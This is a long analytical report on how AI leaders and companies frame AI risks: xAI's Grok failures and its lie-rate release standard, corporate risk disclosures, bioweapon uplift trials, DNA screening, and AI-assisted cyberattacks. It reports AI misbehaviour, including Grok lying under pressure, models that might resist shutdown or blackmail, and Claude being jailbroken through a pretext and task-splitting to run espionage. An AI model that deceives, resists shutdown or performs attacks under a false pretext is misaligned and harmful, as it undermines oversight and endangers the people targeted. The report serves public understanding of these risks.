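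Somebody also has to decide what is true. In June 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user that right-wing political violence had been deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer false and a "major fail", and soon afterwards announced that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain Grok on the result. If Musk is wrong about a disputed fact, this method would make Grok less truthful, with no independent check to reveal the mistake.

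### Grok's failures

Three episodes in 2025 and 2026 tested Musk's claim that xAI's approach is safer:

- **South Africa, May 2025.** Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its standing instructions. It published those instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring.
- **Hitler, July 2025.** Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", days after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if evidence supported them. xAI apologized and said that a code update had made Grok echo extremist posts on X. That week, users also found that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's own posts before answering some controversial questions, and xAI changed its instructions again.
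- **Sexualized images, from December 2025.** X users had Grok undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X restricted the feature. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors and accused British officials of looking for an excuse for censorship.

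None of these failures came close to threatening humanity, but the first two are examples of the danger Musk describes. One person's change to the instructions, or one owner's opinions, reached a very large audience through a system that its makers present as truth-seeking.

### xAI's safety rules and its critics

xAI's frontier safety framework, the *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, covers misuse and loss of control. For loss of control, the company relies on a test called MASK, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The test first establishes what a model believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else and records how often it lies. xAI's standard for release is that a model lies less than half the time. It reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4.

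That is a low standard for a company whose safety argument rests on truthfulness. The test also covers only part of the danger, because a model could be honest under this kind of pressure and still resist being shut down. xAI's February 2025 draft of the framework applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop, and the company missed its own May deadline for the final version.

Outside assessments criticize xAI, but they criticize other companies too. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI and Meta a D for safety, compared with a C+ for Anthropic. No company scored above a D on its plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. The institute has no obvious bias against Musk, who signed its 2023 pause letter and gave it $10 million in 2015. When Reuters asked xAI about the next edition of the institute's safety index that December, it received what seemed to be an automatic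 reply: "Legacy media lies."

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' safety rules, gave Meta 22% and xAI 18% the same July. A later and more detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped across the industry. These scores measure companies' written promises, not their conduct.

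Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI in July 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. They work for competitors, but their complaint was easy to check. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and runs the Center for AI Safety, answered that the company did test the model for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a report the following month. In February 2026 The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety a "dead org" at xAI. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job and that he did not want a powerless department that existed to reassure outsiders. Such a department would be useless, but Musk did not say in his reply who at xAI could stop a release.

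### Why their warnings differ

Business interest explains much of Zuckerberg's emphasis. He warns about power concentrated in governments and rival laboratories, and his proposed solution is the product Meta wants to distribute. Meta makes its money by reaching billions of people, and he contrasts the company with those that build AI for businesses and governments. PPC Land found that the August essay never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in the previous quarter. An agent that serves only its owner's goals would sometimes conflict with advertisers who pay to influence that owner, and Zuckerberg doesn't say whose interests Meta's agent would put first.

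Musk's warnings are harder to explain as marketing, since he began them nine years before he founded xAI. He also supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed in 2024. His belief that nobody can stop AI better explains why he both warns about it and builds it. If AI is coming anyway, one more company adds little danger, and one with the right values might reduce it. At the launch of Grok 4, he said he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

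Musk thinks an AI catastrophe is possible but unstoppable, so he can warn about it constantly without changing what xAI does. He has repeated his estimate of the odds since 2024, and in that time xAI adopted a rule that lets it release a model that lies almost half the time under pressure. Zuckerberg talks less about extinction, but he says Meta held back a model for months over safety.

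## Which risks company documents leave out

Zuckerberg warns about concentrated power and Hassabis about racing, but Saeri and colleagues found no mention of either danger in the public documents of the world's 100 largest companies, which include Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Their study, which the research group MIT FutureTech published in October 2026, compares what companies write about AI risk with what experts fear.

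### How the study worked

The researchers took the 100 largest listed companies on December 15, 2025, and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, for 165 terms such as "deepfake" and "reward hacking", which produced 7,085 passages. They then used GPT-5.2, a language model, to classify whether each passage acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A company acknowledges a risk if it publicly recognizes that the risk exists or matters, even if it doesn't describe a response.

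To check the model, people independently coded 500 of the passages. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and people, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between people. The model was therefore at least as consistent as the people, but people often disagreed about what counts as acknowledging a risk.

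The comparison with experts comes from a companion survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 272 specialists in 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can change their own. Of the 272 specialists, 214 finished all three rounds. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

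If companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm. They gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for power centralization and 16.6% for racing, which the study calls competitive dynamics. With practical, affordable precautions, the estimate for racing fell the most, to 7%, while the estimate for power centralization was still 11%.

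These numbers are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and earlier research found that specialists give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The numbers also cover more than extinction, because a financial loss alone could count as a catastrophe. But the survey ended eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some of the experts might now give higher odds for AI escaping control.

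### Frequent mentions and grave risks

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Companies mentioned discrimination most, ahead of weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy and threats to human creative work.

The study looked separately at the 13 companies among the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI models. The table compares their record with the experts' estimates, this time for severe and catastrophic harm combined. Severe harm begins at $100 million in losses.

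| Risk category in the study | Of the 100 largest companies, how many mention it | Of 13 general-purpose AI developers, how many mention it | Experts' chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 | 11 | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 | 8 | 50% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4 | 4 | 54% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3 | 1 | 47% |
| Misalignment | 2 | 2 | 39% |
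| Power centralization | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0 | 0 | 53% |

Eleven of the 13 developers (85%) mention discrimination, but only two (15%) mention misalignment. The experts thought the two risks about equally likely to do severe harm, so this gap does not show that developers are leaving out the more serious risk. The gap is striking because the experts rated general-purpose developers' responsibility for misalignment at 4.9 on a five-point scale, one of the highest scores in the survey. A hospital or bank can check whether the AI it buys treats patients or borrowers unfairly, but it can do far less about the model's goals.

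Mentions of weapons and cyberattacks are less reassuring than they look. PepsiCo and T-Mobile US count as acknowledging this risk because they told investors that hackers might use AI against them. That is a reasonable business worry, but it has little to do with an engineered virus or a model the company itself built. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher and software firm outside the top 100, was the only company in the sample to mention racing. It warned that some AI sellers might "cut corners" to stay competitive.

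The researchers used a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items, to test whether companies write most about the gravest risks. They ranked 23 of the risks by severity and by how many companies mentioned them, leaving out harm to AI systems themselves, which the experts had found hard to rate. Discrimination, for example, ranks 13th by severity and first by mentions, a difference of 12 places. If no two risks tie, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is this difference for each risk and *n* is the number of risks. It equals 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

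The result was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. Because the interval includes zero, the study does not show that companies avoid the gravest risks. But it is very unlikely that their attention closely follows the experts' order, since that would require a figure near 1.

For each extra point of vulnerability to a risk that experts gave a sector on a five-point scale, companies in that sector were 7.4 percentage points more likely to mention the risk. Responsibility for a risk made no apparent difference. The researchers conclude that companies tend to report what could hurt their own finances and neglect harms that fall on everyone else. That would explain why power centralization is missing from the documents, since the companies most likely to gain power from AI have no financial loss to report.

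### Alphabet and Meta

Building general-purpose models is the main AI role of only three of the 13 companies in the developer group: Alphabet, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. The group also includes Nvidia, Apple, Samsung and Salesforce. The study's tables give results by sector and role, but it also quotes some of what Alphabet and Meta wrote.

Only Alphabet and IBM mentioned misalignment. Alphabet did so in the May 2024 version of Google's frontier safety framework, where it wrote little more than that protection against misaligned AI "may require additional Framework components". Alphabet also wrote about models that automate cyberattacks, models that acquire resources to run copies of themselves, and deepfakes in elections. Its documents therefore cover both of the dangers that Hassabis usually names. They leave out racing and job loss. Of the 13 developers, only IBM mentioned job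 loss.

Meta's documents match its leader's warnings much less well. The passage quoted from its annual report for 2025 is about outsiders attacking Meta's AI systems or stealing its source code and model weights. Zuckerberg had argued against concentrated power by 2024, but the study records no acknowledgement of that risk by Meta. The researchers may not have collected his letter on open models, or may not have counted it. Either way, the filings do not mention this risk, which Zuckerberg calls his greatest worry.

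### Anthropic's share prospectus

The study covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The researchers also excluded model cards, the reports that companies publish about individual models. AI developers often describe deception or resistance to control in these reports, so the two mentions of misalignment understate what developers have published on it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely explained which risk it was meant to reduce.

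Anthropic's share prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, partly fills the gap. It spends 93 of its 335 pages on risk factors, while the prospectus of SpaceX, xAI's owner, spends 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But length proves little, because the second-longest risk section, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives that count along with 69,800 words for Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 for Meta's when it went public.

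Anthropic's IPO prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, and of self-improving AI that passes its flaws on to its successors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the prospectus also covers biological weapons, government surveillance and economic disruption, and mentions a $200 million commitment to study the last of these. In press accounts, the closest it comes to discussing a race between AI companies is a warning that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes.

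This is close to Amodei's own list of dangers, so Anthropic gives the public and its shareholders similar warnings. But the prospectus measures harm by its effect on the company. It says a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could hurt Anthropic's business by damaging the industry's reputation and bringing sweeping regulation. Companies have a legal reason to write such passages, because investors who have been warned about a danger find it harder to sue if it happens. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted many of these warnings whatever Amodei believed.

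### What the safety frameworks cover

Frontier safety frameworks are better than filings for checking which risks companies leave out, because they cover harm to the public and set out what the company should do. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to Stelling and colleagues. Most center on thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop.

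The table compares 2025 versions of the five companies' frameworks, and some of the companies have changed their rules since. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Meta calls its the Frontier AI Framework.

| Risk | Anthropic (May) | OpenAI (April) | Google DeepMind (September) | Meta (February) | xAI (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Covered as misuse |
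| Cyberattacks | Watched, no threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Covered as misuse |
| Loss of control | Threshold for automated AI research | Threshold for AI self-improvement | Threshold for AI research | No threshold | Limit on how often a model lies in a test |
| Power concentration, racing, mass job loss | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

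Bioweapons are the only danger that all five documents treat as central. Four of them address loss of control, but mostly indirectly, through a threshold for automated research. That threshold marks when a model could speed up AI development, which might make control harder, but a model below it could still resist being switched off. Google DeepMind's document also discusses such resistance directly.

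The missing thresholds in the bottom row are understandable in rules that work by testing single models, but the lack of any plan for dangers outside the standard list is harder to excuse. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe".

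Legal pressure may make company documents even vaguer. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, so a company could be fined for breaking any exact promise it makes.

### Where the documents and the speeches part

Leaders' statements and company documents match most closely on misuse, though the documents sometimes treat it as more serious. Zuckerberg mostly says that people can manage biological and chemical risk, but Meta's framework sets thresholds for both kinds of weapon. Altman did not include misuse in the two main dangers he named at the Security Council, while OpenAI still tracked biological weapons and cyberattacks under its framework. Frameworks change more slowly than speeches and were written partly by staff who work on these threats, so they are better evidence of what the companies were preparing for.

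Company leaders warn prominently about loss of control, but their companies' written safeguards against it are thin. Amodei and Altman both put it first in September 2026, and Musk has warned about it for 12 years. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly describe open research questions where they should describe protections, which may mean that nobody yet knows how to control a very capable model. If so, the companies are being candid in their frameworks, but the frameworks also weaken any leader's assurance that his company has the problem under control.

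The gap between leaders' warnings and company documents is widest for power concentration. Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg have each called it one of their main concerns, but no framework in the table sets a threshold for it. Voting rules, outside directors and limits on government contracts would be more natural ways to address it than model tests.

Some frameworks do mention racing, but as a reason to relax the rules. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases is one example. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors in ways that could weaken standards across the industry. If one company lowers its protections, the others can cite that to justify lowering theirs.

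## Why bioweapons are the standard example, and how strong the evidence is

Bioweapons are the only danger that all five companies treat as central in their safety frameworks. Amodei, who worries more about biology than about any other way of using AI for mass destruction, made the fullest public case for this concern in his January 2026 essay. His argument is about people misusing AI, so it would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

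### Motive and ability

Amodei argues that killing on a large scale takes both a motive and the ability to act on it. Someone who could make and release a dangerous pathogen today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined character. Such a person has a lot to lose and rarely wants to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, but lacks the training. Amodei suspects that motive and ability occur together less often than chance would suggest.

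Amodei names exceptions, among them Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them spread a contagious disease, which he thinks was beyond even their abilities.

AI could supply the missing ability. Amodei worries less about a model that recites facts than about one that coaches a person for weeks or months and works out why a step failed, much as technical support helps someone repair a computer. People could then have the ability without the education and temperament that usually come with it. Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible. But he sees a serious risk that, across millions of people and a few years, someone will carry out an attack that could kill millions.

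The expected number of capable attackers is the number of people with the motive multiplied by the share of them who have the ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people have the motive and one in 10,000 of them has the ability. The expected number is then 0.1. If AI raised the share to one in 100, the expected number would be 10, even though nobody had become more violent. If AI only doubled the share, it would be 0.2. The argument therefore depends on both how much uplift AI provides and how likely success was without it.

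### Amodei's replies to skeptics

In 2023, skeptics told Anthropic that everything a model could say about pathogens was already on Google. Amodei replies that this was never true, because a web search does not provide certain key steps or much of the practical know-how. He says that by the end of 2023, models were clearly adding something for some steps.

For 2023, the published tests support the skeptics more than he acknowledges. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain over the internet alone. The research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model.

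The objection is much weaker now. The same review describes a 2026 experiment in which beginners using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners using only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. But nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

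Skeptics then argued that knowledge is not a weapon and that a model cannot take someone through the whole process. Amodei answers with Anthropic's measurements. He writes that by mid-2025 its models may have been "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, which is why the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. In January he thought models without safeguards were probably close to being able to help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not one in biology, make a weapon from start to finish. He was describing known threats, and wrote that creating a wholly new kind of dangerous organism would take a model far more capable than any that existed.

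The estimate of doubling or tripling is hard to interpret because he does not say what the chance was before. Tripling a one-in-a-million chance is much less alarming than tripling a 10% chance. The estimate also comes from the company that sells the models, though a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to spend more on protection.

Another objection is that society can block bioweapons without restricting AI, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Amodei supports screening and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order containing the genetic sequence of a deadly historical virus. He calls screening a complement to AI safeguards, not a substitute. He is right that screening alone is not enough, and AI may weaken it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median expert on a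 test of evading DNA screening.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that few attackers would choose bioweapons. A pathogen may infect the person who releases it and cannot easily be aimed at chosen victims. The work takes months, which requires more patience than most disturbed people have, and it doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists can be very patient, and that a rare motive "only has to materialize once".

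This reply justifies precautions, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. The September 11 hijackers, his example of patient terrorists, spent their time on an attack that involved no biology. There is some evidence that people with bad intentions consult chatbots about biology. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* (2026), a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting, describes a suspected plot in India in 2025 in which a doctor and others allegedly used chatbots to look up how to make a deadly toxin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

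### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best public test of whether AI can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. Between June and August 2025, the researchers brought 153 people, mostly undergraduates, into a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of relevant lab experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

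The researchers set five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus. Participants could choose which ones to attempt, but they had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce the virus. They had equipment and materials but no instructions, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, so AI produced no detectable benefit on the main outcome. AI users did better on the smaller measures. They had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. Even so, both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

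Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI made beginners about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI making success a quarter less likely to AI making it more than twice as likely. Anthropic's "doubling" falls inside this range and "tripling" falls just outside it, though the comparison is rough because the company's figure came from different tasks.

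The trial was also too small to settle the question. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. If Anthropic's lower figure were exactly right, a trial of this size would fail to detect the effect about two times in three.

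The result still counts against confident predictions. Before the trial, biology experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. They overestimated both how well the beginners would do and how much AI would help them. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

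### Why the trial cannot settle the matter for 2026 models

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a more specific reason in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later joint analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. They examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI.

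They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and join them. According to the original records, 56 of the 77 people with AI had requested the right pieces but only 12 finished the task, so poor hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four others used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

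Choosing the pieces is done on a computer, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, though perhaps not much more, since 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed. Those 29 were probably also more able than the rest, so their 41% success rate may be too optimistic for beginners in general.

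SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also dispute that inexperience will keep attackers out, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But very few beginners completed the whole sequence, with or without AI.

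Companies have mostly tested newer models without laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which Reflection, an American AI developer, asked beginners to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Because it compared two AI models, it could show only whether Beam was more dangerous than what was already available, not how much either model added to a web search. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but they are at an early stage.

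Scientists remain divided, and MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few think current safeguards are enough. Digi24 quotes Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, who thinks AI amplifies existing expertise. On that view, the more immediate danger comes from organizations that already have laboratories and trained staff. The loner Amodei describes would still need equipment and materials that a chatbot cannot provide.

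### The joint letter on synthetic DNA

On June 4, 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a letter urging American legislators to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The letter appears in full in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organize the letter.

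The signers want the law to cover both suppliers of synthetic genetic material and manufacturers of the machines that make it. Before shipping an order, a company would check the requested sequence for signs of danger and verify that the customer is legitimate. It would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed, including one split into harmless-looking orders. The signers asked Congress to act during the current session and suggested that states consider their own requirements, based on existing guidelines.

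The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US government body, counted 69 signers in the first week (NSCEB, 2026). They included Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk is on the published list. Other signers included leaders of the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, former national security officials, the Nobel laureate David Baker, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who has often criticized exaggerated claims about AI.

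Skeptics could sign the letter because it claims little about AI. The signers say that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but they call the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed". They add that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. Semafor described the letter as a call for "laws to prevent AI being used to create bioweapons", although it proposes no rule for AI models. Amodei asked for mandatory testing of models separately, in his June essay.

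Congress did not act as quickly as the signers wanted. On November 5 the White House issued a screening policy that covers only people and organizations receiving federal money for life sciences research. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Amodei's loner is one of the individuals left out. Bills from members of both parties would cover privately funded groups and individuals, but neither chamber had passed one by mid-November.

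### Why the example suits a company

A bioweapon is a concrete threat that listeners understand at once, and companies can test for part of the risk. They can ask a model difficult virology questions, set a threshold and announce safeguards when the model crosses it. Nobody has a comparable test for whether AI is concentrating power. But the ease of testing can mislead, because a model may do very well on written questions and still give beginners little help in a laboratory, as happened in the 2025 trial.

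In the usual bioweapons warning, the threat also comes from an outsider, a terrorist who misuses the product while the company tries to stop him. In warnings about loss of control, the product itself is the danger, and in warnings about concentrated power, the danger may be the company. Real cases of suspected misuse can be less clear. Anthropic reported in September that researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins in five cases, according to Digi24. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so a company cannot always tell malicious users from legitimate ones.

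Politicians of both parties can oppose bioterrorism without taking a position on AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the momentum behind DNA screening to national security concerns in both parties, industry support, and recent biosecurity incidents. Ben Brooks, an AI policy researcher who signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, called the signers "unusual bedfellows" and the issue "tractable" (Berkman Klein, *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 2026).

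Finally, other industries would carry out part of the remedy. DNA manufacturers would do the screening that the letter asks for, and AI companies would pay nothing for it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune that the executives wanted safeguards against a threat "their own technology has helped create". The manufacturers had their own reason to sign, because those that already screen orders compete with suppliers that skip the expense, and a law would make everyone pay it. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks of such a law.

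But AI companies have also spent their own money on this danger. Anthropic pays for classifiers that block dangerous answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain, alongside £100 million from the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026). They could end up giving less, but this is a stronger sign of concern than the letter.

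Convenience also doesn't explain why Altman left misuse out of the two main dangers he named at the Security Council. The worry about biological weapons did not start with AI companies, and people outside the industry share it. DNA suppliers set up a group to prevent misuse in 2009, years before chatbots could discuss virology. Ken McCallum, the head of the British intelligence service MI5, has warned that AI could give terrorists easier access to biological weapons.

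### Severity and weak defenses

Supporters of the focus on biology can defend it even if the evidence of uplift is weak. A 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, far more than almost any cyberattack would cause. Attackers also have the advantage in biology, and the first proof that an attack is possible might be an actual attack, so precautions must be in place beforehand.

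This is a good reason for safeguards and DNA screening, which are cheap compared with a pandemic, but a weaker reason for putting bioweapons ahead of every other danger. Loss of control could be at least as deadly and just as hard to reverse, and Amodei himself worries more about a seizure of power. Bioweapons are among the gravest risks because an attack could be so severe, but they are used as the example so often partly because they are a convenient one.

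### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

The most useful new evidence would be a larger laboratory trial with 2026 models, with their safeguards switched off. The necessary size follows from a standard formula. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = 8.57 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

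people. Hong and colleagues planned for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they aimed for. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% they actually observed would take about 350 per group, or 700 in all. A longer trial in which more beginners succeeded would need fewer.

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR (2026). If the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, the larger trial would cost about $9 million, much less than the commitments to the British laboratory. METR suggests that AI companies could pool money for such trials or that government AI safety institutes could run them, and it thinks the trials could now be faster.

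A second group of participants should have some university training in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such people may gain more than beginners because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. If so, trials with beginners understate the danger from an angry biology graduate. Researchers should also repeat the test with the safeguards on and with open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. Comparing the results would show how much the companies' safeguards help.

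No trial can measure how many people would choose this kind of attack. To estimate that, researchers would need police and AI companies to publish how often people seek AI help with one, how far they get and whether the AI's answers made a difference. Investigators in the Indian case could not establish whether the answers made a difference.

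## How cyberattacks moved from a side remark to a leading warning

In January 2026, Amodei gave cyberattacks "a brief mention" after a long discussion of biological weapons, though he already predicted that AI would come to carry out most cyberattacks and become "a serious and unprecedented threat" to computer systems around the world. By June he was listing them first, and wrote that they could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. In September OpenAI gave one of its models the highest cyber rating in its framework. Real attacks and outside tests explain much of this change, though some critics think marketing explains part of it.

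### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Amodei's remark in January that AI had already carried out large-scale espionage fits a case his company, Anthropic, had investigated. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), blames a group backed by the Chinese state.

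The attackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then looked for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

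That percentage is hard to interpret because it measures effort rather than difficulty. People still picked the targets, built the system that directed Claude and decided when to go further. Claude also claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands in total, often several per second.

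Many security specialists were unimpressed. One consultant complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would help others detect the attackers, and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called it a marketing stunt in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the attack looked like "a hybrid model" of people and AI. Another expert in the same article thought Anthropic might have overstated the autonomy, but he found some details convincing, including Claude's false findings and the low success rate, which make Claude look less capable. The safest conclusion is that people directed a real campaign in which AI did a large amount of routine work.

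### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organizations, including Amazon's cloud business, through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before others had equally capable models. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

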